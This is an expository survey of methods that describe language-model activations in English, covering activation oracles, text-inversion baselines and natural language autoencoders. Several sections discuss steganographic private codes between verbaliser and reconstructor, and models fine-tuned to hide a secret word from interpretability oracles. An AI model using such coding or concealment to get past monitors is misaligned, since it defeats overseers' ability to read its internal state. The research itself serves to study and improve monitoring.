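Stray material from a source also appears when a language model reads plain text, without a sentence vector. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it made him a school bus driver. When told that he likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

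Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts with an irrelevant concept, such as koalas, and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. Each pair scores 1 if the test prompt's output is more similar to the concept than the control's output, 0 if it is less similar, and 0.5 for a tie. The average score, called the Leak-Rate, should be about 50% if the concept has no effect. All 13 models scored well above that. GPT-4o reached between 70% and 85%, depending on the similarity measure. People who judged outputs from the largest Llama 3 model in the study gave a rate of 67%, a little below the automatic scores.

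The output "eucalyptus leaves" shares no word with the prompt. It reflects the model's association between koalas and eucalyptus, but doesn't restate the idea that a man likes koalas. An output can therefore depend on a source's meaning without using any of its words or restating its content. When Gonen and colleagues began the prompts in Chinese or Hebrew and ended them in English, human judges still found leakage from GPT-4o at similar rates, so the effect doesn't require a shared word form.

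Two of their other results bear on the rain samples. First, models sometimes picked up the literal sense of an idiom. In one continuation, a woman who "got cold feet" about speaking stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle. This happened even with the idiom's words in the models' input, so "spring" turning from a season into a water source does not prove that BigVAE's vector stored only the word. Second, the Llama models leaked most when they always chose the most likely next token, so removing randomness from BigVAE's sampling might make its sentences tidier without reducing leakage.

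Leakage also occurs when the concept belongs to someone else. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models prompts in which Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine leaked, four of them more than when the prompt mentioned only one person. Two of the nine were variants of a later version of Mistral 7B, the model behind BigVAE. This gives another possible reading of the good rain sample. The vector could contain rain and happiness, and push the story towards both, without recording that the narrator was happy because of the rain. The words "because she loved the rain" suggest that it did record this, but that explanation is easy to guess for a happy girl in a rainstorm.

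A model can get a low leakage score by ignoring the context. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest generally leaked least, partly because it tended to ignore the earlier context. It wrote that the character saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. Some high scores were also misleading, because the Leak-Rate counts "green house" as leakage even when the prompt has described the house as green and the character is looking at it. It is similarly unclear whether "rain" in the third BigVAE sample is leakage or a sensible word to use there.

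A count of source words can also miss strong influence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and had them write stories. The word never appeared in any story, but when the secret was "lighthouse", one story had an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Holtzman and West then had a language model read two stories written with different secrets and pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but for five of the seven writing models, the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time. They showed each pair in both orders because several of the reading models favoured one position.

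When told to avoid everything associated with the secret, most writers produced stories for which accuracy fell below chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 78% to 25%. In one story written with the secret "patience", a man hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. The reader chose the wrong story so consistently that reversing its answers would usually have recovered the secret. A test should look for scores on both sides of 50%, because a secret also influences the text when the writer avoids it.

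The same forced choice would work for BigVAE. A judge would see two outputs, both generated in the context of the girl and her dog, one from the vector of the rain text and one from an unrelated vector, and would pick the one that goes with the rain text. Copied phrases such as "every part of" would make this too easy, so the experimenter could first delete from both outputs every word that occurs in either source text, and measure how far accuracy falls. If the judge still did well, the vector would have carried something other than the words, though perhaps only the topic.

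## Do models that describe activations read the model or its prompt?

Pressman trained an encoder to produce BigVAE's vectors. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to describe the activations of ordinary language models in plain English. The model under study is called the target, and the model that writes the description is called the verbaliser. Verbalisers often answer questions about a target correctly, but the answer may reflect something the target has computed, only the wording of the target's prompt, or information already stored in the verbaliser.

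### How a verbaliser works

A verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the experimenter puts an activation from the target where the placeholder's vector would go. The rest of the prompt asks about the placeholder, so the verbaliser treats the activation much like a word it has read. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the general procedure:

1. The target reads a source text, and the experimenters save its activation *h* from one layer and position.
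2. A function *f* converts *h* into the verbaliser's format. If target and verbaliser are the same model, *f* can leave *h* unchanged.
3. The verbaliser processes a second prompt, with the placeholder in it, up to a chosen layer.
4. The experimenters replace the vector at the placeholder with *f*(*h*), and the verbaliser continues from there.

The second prompt determines whether the experimenters get a description ("Tell me facts about X") or a single fact ("The capital of X is"). The verbaliser never receives the source text, so its only information about that text comes from *h*. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the verbaliser's later layers can add information that *h* does not contain. If *h* comes from the word "France" and the output is "Paris", *h* may encode the capital or only the country.

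They also decoded the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The early layers produced "Great Britain", later ones "the Great Depression", and still later ones "Alexander the Great". By that point, the activation at "Great" must have contained some information from the words before it. The two earlier answers look like the verbaliser's guesses at a name containing "Great".

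Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at the same time, with prompts such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". They also measured how much each output word owes to the activation. For output words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the relevancy score of word *i* is

p(*y*ᵢ | *h*, prompt, earlier words) − p(*y*ᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the activation holds only the mountain's name, the words after the name should score near zero, because a model that has just written "Mount Everest" might well continue that way without the activation. The score provides a no-vector control for each word, but a word copied from the source can score as highly as one that expresses the source's meaning.

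### Training the verbaliser

Patchscopes and SelfIE do not require training the verbaliser. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. It also inserts the activations from every token position in a layer, which gives the verbaliser much more information about the source text than a single activation would.

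Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples and called the resulting verbalisers activation oracles. The examples are of three kinds:

- 64,000 are questions from the LIT training data about an assistant's instructions, which might tell it to talk like a pirate.
- 336,000 are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive.
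- 600,000 are exercises in predicting the tokens just before or just after those that supplied the activations.

In most of their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues add the target's activation *v* to the placeholder's vector *h* instead of replacing it:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the formula shrinks *v* to a fifth of its length before adding it. Only the direction of *v* matters, so one oracle can take activations from layers with different typical lengths.

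### A baseline that sees only the text

Li and colleagues tested LIT and Patchscopes on six sets of factual questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalisers. In one set, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbaliser must name its currency. The target and the verbaliser started as the same model, which also served as the text-only baseline. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets.

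| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The scoring was generous to Patchscopes. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the verbaliser, which gave 32 answers with Llama, and counted it as a success if any of them was correct. Patchscopes' average was also unstable, rising to 0.49 when they ran the same test on their hardware in a different order. The text-only model was at a disadvantage because the answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and an untuned model tends to be wordy.

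LIT beat the baseline on some sets. With Llama, it named an athlete's sport correctly 84% of the time, while the baseline, answering from the text, was correct 76% of the time. LIT may have scored higher because it drew on something in the activations, or only because its training taught it to answer briefly.

Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. These questions require no privileged information, since the same model can answer them from the text. The result is therefore a stronger criticism of the tests than of the verbalisers. LIT might still read facts that the target has retrieved, but it could score just as high on these questions without doing so.

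### Answering from recovered text

Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbaliser could recover the source text from the activations. They trained separate inversion models on 8.8 million passages to reproduce the text from layer 15 activations. Recovery from the activations at all positions was nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. From a single activation, the better of two inversion models for Llama scored only 13. Its errors resemble those of Rep2Text. For example, it changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

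They gave the recovered texts to an ordinary copy of Llama, which answered the questions without any activations. The table shows the accuracies. The single-activation column gives the accuracy for the better inversion model.

| Question | LIT | Text recovered from all activations | Patchscopes | Text recovered from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
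| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With all activations, the recovered text matches LIT's average score of 0.64. With one activation, it matches or beats Patchscopes on half the sets but scores much lower on athletes and stars, where a wrong name makes the answer wrong. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts. When Li and colleagues limited it to one attempt, from layer 15, it scored between 0.06 and 0.16.

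Researchers now call this rival explanation text inversion, meaning that the verbaliser in effect recovers the source text and answers from it. The experiment shows that text inversion would be enough to produce LIT's scores, but not that LIT actually works this way.

### Whose knowledge the answers show

In their third experiment, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbaliser did not have. They invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. In the test, the target received only "My name is" and a name, and the verbaliser had to complete phrases about that person, such as one beginning "The country of origin for". Recovering the target's prompt would give the verbaliser the name but none of the facts.

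There were three versions of the facts. In the original version they fit the stereotypes that a name suggests. In the shuffled version the same names have other people's facts, and in the fantasy version both names and facts are made up. These are the accuracies for country of origin when all the models were versions of Llama:

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
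| Original | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored 72% on the original version, but the results on the other two versions suggest that it was not reading the target. On the fantasy version, both verbalisers scored zero for all six attributes, even though the target had learned the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted the target directly, with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it scored 0.86 for countries and between 0.50 and 0.92 for the other attributes.

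The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same kind of answer against both the shuffled facts and the original ones. With activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT gave the shuffled country 3% of the time and the original, stereotypical country 94% of the time, so its answers were evidently based on the name. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled version for sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but those questions have few likely answers, and a text-only model with the same number of attempts reached 0.19 on both.

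Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement. They trained the verbaliser on a larger set of fantasy people and used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them, as the target. A verbaliser that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27 over the six attributes. When both models had been trained on fantasy people and the questions concerned people absent from the verbaliser's training, it averaged 0.24. The comparison is rough because the verbaliser was trained on different people in the two tests, but there is no sign that what the target had learned helped.

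However, a model that can complete "Gravos Brixuna is from" may not retrieve the country while it reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In that case, the activations lack the fact and even a perfect verbaliser would fail. Li and colleagues trained probes on such activations in the larger set, where each attribute had at most ten possible values. The probes' accuracy averaged 0.25, which suggests the facts were present only weakly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that LIT makes up answers from its own knowledge than that it overlooks facts clearly present in the activations.

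Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles on a new set of 100 people. They trained each oracle only on the original model's activations, then applied it to a copy that had learned the facts. With the three open models, the oracles' accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Text inversion can't supply these answers, so the oracles seem to extract some of what the target has learned. Testing the oracles on activations from the original model, which never learned the facts, would show how many correct answers are lucky guesses.

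The open models targeted by these oracles answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the models' activations may not hold the facts robustly. The oracles' low scores on these models therefore don't show that the oracles read activations badly.

### Why a correct answer does not separate meaning from wording

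Let *h* stand for the activations, *q* for the question, *a* for the answer and *x* for a possible source text. A verbaliser that worked purely by text inversion would answer with probability

p(*a* | *h*, *q*) = Σₓ p(*x* | *h*) × p(*a* | *x*, *q*)

The sum runs over all possible source texts. If the activations are enough to identify the text, one *x* has nearly all the probability, and the right-hand side becomes p(*a* | *x*, *q*), which is the text-only baseline.

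Suppose the target has read "It rained all night and the river flooded the lower field", and the verbaliser is asked whether this is good news for the farmer. The target may have represented the event as bad news, and the verbaliser may have read that. Or the verbaliser may have recovered the sentence and made the judgement itself. The answer would be "no" in either case, and we couldn't tell which had happened by checking whether the answer uses new wording.

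This is hard to avoid because a typical language model's activations identify its input, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. Giving the verbaliser a single activation makes the input text harder to recover, but a few recovered keywords may be enough to answer many questions. A better test needs cases where the recoverable text and the target model's internal state point to different answers.

### Keeping the words and changing the state

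In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried to construct such cases for the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. They point out that these oracles are especially likely to rely on text inversion because well over half of the training examples involve predicting nearby words.

One test used 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked necessary information. For example, one problem said a swimming pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the other gave only the pool's area. Jakkli and colleagues picked 54 phrases from the target's reasoning that give no hint whether anything is missing, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations at each phrase and asked whether the target lacked information.

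| Problem | Phrase comes from | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning on the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the complete problem, spliced in | 57% |

Splicing lets the experimenters compare the same words after a complete problem and after an incomplete one. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing, so it seems to have responded mainly to the words themselves. However, the target may not have represented the gap at those tokens, in which case the oracle could not have detected it there.

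In another test, the target model was about to change course in its reasoning, and the oracle had correctly explained why. Jakkli and colleagues rewrote the earlier reasoning to give a different reason for the change, but kept the words at the measured position the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and all eight new explanations restated a keyword from just before the measured position. For example, the reasoning behind 17 × 23 = 391 originally used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle then described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". The activations evidently carried information about earlier words, so the oracle was using more than the token at the measured position. But recovering those words would explain its answers as well as reading a deeper state would.

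Jakkli and colleagues also found cases in which the activations seemed to add nothing. Qwen3 models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them. When asked what the target was hiding, the oracle sometimes gave fuller answers without activations than with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently also made it more likely to state them.

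The oracle's best result came from steering, in which experimenters add a vector to the target's activations as it writes. When they added a weak vector for "pirate", the target's text barely changed and a language model that read it detected no difference, but the oracle detected the shift. Text inversion can't easily explain this result. However, an added vector may be much easier to read than a state that arises during ordinary reasoning.

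A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks for verbalisers: testing them on tasks that text inversion can't solve, and running them without activations.

### Improved oracles and AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training to discourage text inversion. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then write a question about the later part. The question was meant to be unanswerable from the wording of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, made the inserted activations stronger, and used the target's own reasoning instead of web text for the word-prediction exercises.

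To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tasks. One task uses the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain, from 0.244 to 0.310, came from the new questions. The oracle also made fewer false claims and gave less generic answers, though the researchers say it still hallucinates often.

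Jakkli and colleagues had found that the oracle could barely tell whether a user's stated preference had swayed the target's answer. Bauer and colleagues disagree with this part of the earlier criticism, attributing near-chance results on such tasks largely to the oracles' habit of answering "no" to everything. On a similar task, the original oracle got 50% of its answers right, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). However, Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60, not just accuracy, so the explanation covers their result only if they calculated AUC from the written answers instead of the probabilities.

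The amount of input also affects the quality of the answers. Asked why a target was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than an ordinary Qwen3-8B's when given the full text, but the oracle had special training and the ordinary model did not. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues gave a model the same training with text in place of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

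Even a confirmed tie would not show that the activations hold only wording. As they point out, the text-trained model is a copy of the target, so it can compute the same activations from the text. A tie would mean that the oracle is no better than the text-trained model at monitoring the target. The same applies to Li and colleagues' text-only baseline, which also used a copy of the target.

### Recovering the text openly

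In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead make text inversion an explicit step. An inverter first reconstructs the source text from a single activation, without seeing the question. A separate, unmodified language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error was already in the reconstructed text.

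Zhao and colleagues first trained the inverter to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens. They then sampled eight reconstructions for each activation and trained the inverter to prefer the better ones. The reward combined the gist of the text (35%), its details (35%) and its proper nouns and numbers (30%). On questions about the source texts, an inverter for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.458 before this second stage and 0.608 after four rounds of it. LIT scored 0.475 and the activation oracle scored 0.423.

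The method also invented fewer details. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text outside its training data, it made up the patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three verbalisers that answer questions directly. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the other three. The extra training also reduced accuracy for the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as the question-answering model scored without any text.

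In a test with a smaller model, rewarding the decoder only for gist raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363, but the score for matching names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201. Rewarding only names and numbers raised the names-and-numbers score to 0.242 and left the gist score almost unchanged. The activations were the same in both cases, so an output that keeps the meaning but loses the wording may reflect the decoder's training rather than what the activation holds.

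This method makes errors easier to trace, but the original objection still applies. The questions are about the source text, so recovering that text perfectly would be enough for a perfect score. If the target model drew a conclusion that the text doesn't state, the answer could reflect it only if the inverter happened to write it down.

### When an oracle fails to name what is there

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) showed that training can make an oracle miss a concept that the activations contain. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without using it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, and expected each oracle to specialize in the secret word of the copy it was trained on.

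For the copies that trained only on the game and gave hints freely, the best result instead came from an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B, which named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. This is probably because the concept was present throughout the same-secret oracles' training but was never the answer to a question, so they learned to ignore it.

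The 94% shows that the word was recoverable from the activations. The word also seems to have reached the failing oracles' own activations, because probes on them identified it far more often than chance. Removing the fine-tuning from the oracles' middle layers (18 to 23) made the correct word more probable again. In another test, the target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets. Oracles trained on "leaf" gave that word a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

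These results cover five artificial secrets in one model, and the gap was much smaller for copies trained to refuse all requests for the word. Oracles may rarely miss concepts this way in other settings. But even one example shows that an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. A second oracle with different training, or a probe, can sometimes find what the first one missed.

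## Natural language autoencoders and rewording tests

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without the chosen questions and known answers that an activation oracle requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026. A verbaliser describes an activation in English, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

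Because the bottleneck is text, experimenters can reword it and check whether the reconstruction gets worse, which they can't do with a vector. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, but cautioned that its outputs were often plausible yet usually guesses about the text around the activation rather than good descriptions of the activation itself.

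### How the method works

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Training repeats these steps:

1. The target reads some text, and the experimenters save its activation *h* from one token position and one layer. For the Claude models in the main evaluations, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives *h* in place of a word's vector in a fixed prompt and writes a description *d*.
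3. The reconstructor reads *d*. It has only the target's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a simple transformation that turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.

The loss is the average of that distance over many activations and descriptions:

loss = E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict activations from descriptions. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it outputs separate words, and a small change in its weights changes only how likely each description is, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

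Since an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. One passage on Korean history breaks off at "in the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions a formal chronicle of court intrigue and notes that the name "Jos" needs completing. So even before reinforcement learning, the verbaliser learns to report both what a text is about and how it is worded.

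During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser's word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start. This preserves its way of writing, whereas in a VAE such a penalty limits information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress that only the warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, since the loss itself requires neither readable text nor any connection in meaning between *d* and *h*. In some early runs without a warm start, the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved.

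### The reconstruction score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²] / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always returning *h̄* gives an FVE of 0, and exact reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the test set was (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.5, 0) for the first activation and makes an error of the same size on the other three, the average squared error is 0.25, so the FVE is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75.

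The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the one before. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of a description is true. A true statement may not raise the FVE at all. If a description correctly narrows the choice in the example to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the reconstructor's best guess is their midpoint, (0, 0). This is the same guess as before, so the FVE stays at 0. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses a similar example to criticise the score. False statements can also produce a high FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language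 Autoencoders* (2026) cites an NLA that began with implausible descriptions and still reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA.

### Rewording the description

Two models trained together could develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser might write "large" when the source is a news report and "big" when it is fiction. A person would learn nothing from this choice, but the reconstructor could use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this steganography. To look for it, they changed the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor and measured how far the FVE fell.

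| Change to the description | What it keeps | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the points | Every sentence | Small drop |
| Paraphrasing | The meaning | Small drop |
| Translating into French | The meaning | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence, without contradictory claims | Only some of the claims | Substantial drop |
| Compressing to two or three sentences | The main points | Substantial drop |

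Translation is the most demanding of the three changes that keep the meaning, because it replaces nearly every English word and changes much of the word order. A translator would probably use "grand" for both "large" and "big", so the code in the example would disappear. Since the FVE hardly fell, the reconstructor must rely mostly on something that the English and French versions share. If a code had been developing, the gap between the original and the reworded descriptions would also probably have widened during training, but it did not.

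A code could survive translation if it lay in the content of the descriptions rather than their wording. One NLA description of a rhyme about a rabbit includes the invented quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." If the verbaliser added a white jacket whenever an activation had some unrelated property, the jacket would still appear in a French translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the term "co-adapted private code" for false wording that the reconstruction depends on, when that wording is a convention between one verbaliser and its reconstructor. Rewording can't expose a private code that lies in the content, but replacing the reconstructor with an independent one can.

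The rewording tests also don't show whether the target's activation holds meaning or copied wording, because they reword the description and not the source. For example, if a description includes the detail that a line ends with "grab it", a French translation can keep that detail. If the reconstructor works equally well from the translation, it doesn't depend on the description's wording, but the description still conveys the source's wording. Testing the activation itself would require rewording the source and checking whether the descriptions stay the same.

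The losses under compression and coherent rewriting are harder to interpret. The description of the rabbit rhyme suggests several endings, including "He was a hungry rabbit" and "That silly habit". A version that keeps only one of them reads better but gives the reconstructor less information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore expected the losses and do not regard them as clear evidence of steganography. That is reasonable, but they note that the gap may have grown late in training. Either a developing code or increasingly dense descriptions would widen it. Training a new reconstructor on the compressed descriptions would help distinguish these explanations. If it recovered most of the lost accuracy, the information must have survived the compression, and the original reconstructor must have depended on how the longer version expressed it.

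### Copying the input

The verbaliser could also get a good score by recovering the source text and quoting it. This should work well because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own layers. The reconstructor can therefore compute much the same activation from the quoted text as the target did, without any description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the source word for word, but are not mostly quotation. A description can't copy the whole source, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts. The researchers suggest that, with so little space, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

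However, the verbaliser may not need to quote much. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on activations from Qwen3-8B. The last few words of a text evidently determine much of the activation at its final token, so the length limit does little to prevent useful copying.

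How much an NLA quotes depends on what the verbaliser receives. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA, which receives a single activation, quoted an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the source. A variant that receives activations from 12 neighbouring positions quoted an average of 11.2. Its FVE was about 0.8, most of which could in principle come from quotation. The variant did about as well as other NLAs on Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, so they do not currently consider the copying a major problem.

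An average of 2.8 tokens is too short for verbatim copying to explain much of the standard NLA's score, but this figure does not count near-copies. One source text ends with "would like to raise awareness of", and the standard NLA's description contains "We hope this event raises awareness of" in quotation marks. The description reveals most of the phrase, but only two consecutive words match exactly.

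### Which claims are false

That source text is about a Korean language programme whose prizes include Cornell gift cards. The description correctly mentions a university event that promotes Korean, but places it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Rep2Text's reconstructions had the same fault.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such confabulations in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from each description, sort them by how specific they were, and compare them with the source text. The claims fell into three groups:

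- themes, for example that the text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty
- entities, for example that it mentions a historical figure named Jungjong
- details, such as alleged quotations

The source text supported claims about themes in natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions more often than claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the source. For instance, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Anthropic therefore advises people to read NLA descriptions for their themes and not to trust single claims.

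We can't conclude that the activation holds themes but not details. A verbaliser that picks up only the topic can invent fitting details from its own knowledge. The warm start also trains the verbaliser to write about themes. As Zhao and colleagues' inverter showed, the choice of reward can also affect the balance between themes and details.

Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and checked how many claims at the final token also appeared at earlier positions. True claims recurred more often than false ones. This makes sense for details the verbaliser invents by chance, since a second sample would probably contain different ones. Repetition is less helpful for catching systematic errors, such as a stereotype the verbaliser applies at every position.

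They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim increased it more than removing an unrelated one. The results were too noisy for checking individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor that responds to closeness rather than truth would produce this ordering, because true claims about a text are on average the closest to it. They have a point, since a test of truth would not rank a related falsehood above an unrelated one. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test does not cover claims about the model's reasoning.

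Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat with longer training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports a worse trend in NLAs retrained on three open models, where the correlation between FVE and an index of confabulation was 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training easily correlate, so these figures do not prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The two studies used different models and measures, but neither found that a higher FVE brought fewer false claims.

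### Worse prose and more information

The writing became steadily worse during training, while the descriptions of all three Claude models became more informative on five prediction tasks. Some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on one classification task rose only from 83% to 86%.

The description of the rabbit rhyme is badly written but informative. Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had not yet written the next one. The description includes the ungrammatical phrase "it's what he'd eat it", but it also repeatedly mentions a rabbit, and Opus 4.6 went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". Neither that phrase nor the word "rabbit" occurs in the source line. Bad grammar in the BigVAE samples often came with stray source words, but copying can't explain it here.

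Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not find the decline surprising, because the training never rewards good writing. They normally base the verbaliser's reward on the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was much better at the same FVE, though training was slower and some evaluation scores were slightly lower. Broken sentences may therefore reveal more about how the verbaliser learned to write than about the activation.

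However, the descriptions can become more informative without becoming more abstract. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full source text would probably do well on all five tasks. The improvement shows that the descriptions convey more information, but some of that information could be recovered text.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a harder comparison, testing whether Qwen3-8B could infer from a text a blogger's age group, the period when an old book was written, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen3-8B did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the document itself. Li and colleagues had found no such advantage on average.

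The descriptions must therefore have made some information easier to use than it was in the text. The text already contained that information, since the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when both read the documents. Some of the advantage may also come from the warm start. A Claude model wrote the summaries used there, which may have taught the verbaliser to comment on the kind of text and its author. A text-trained baseline like the one Bauer and colleagues tried would be fairer.

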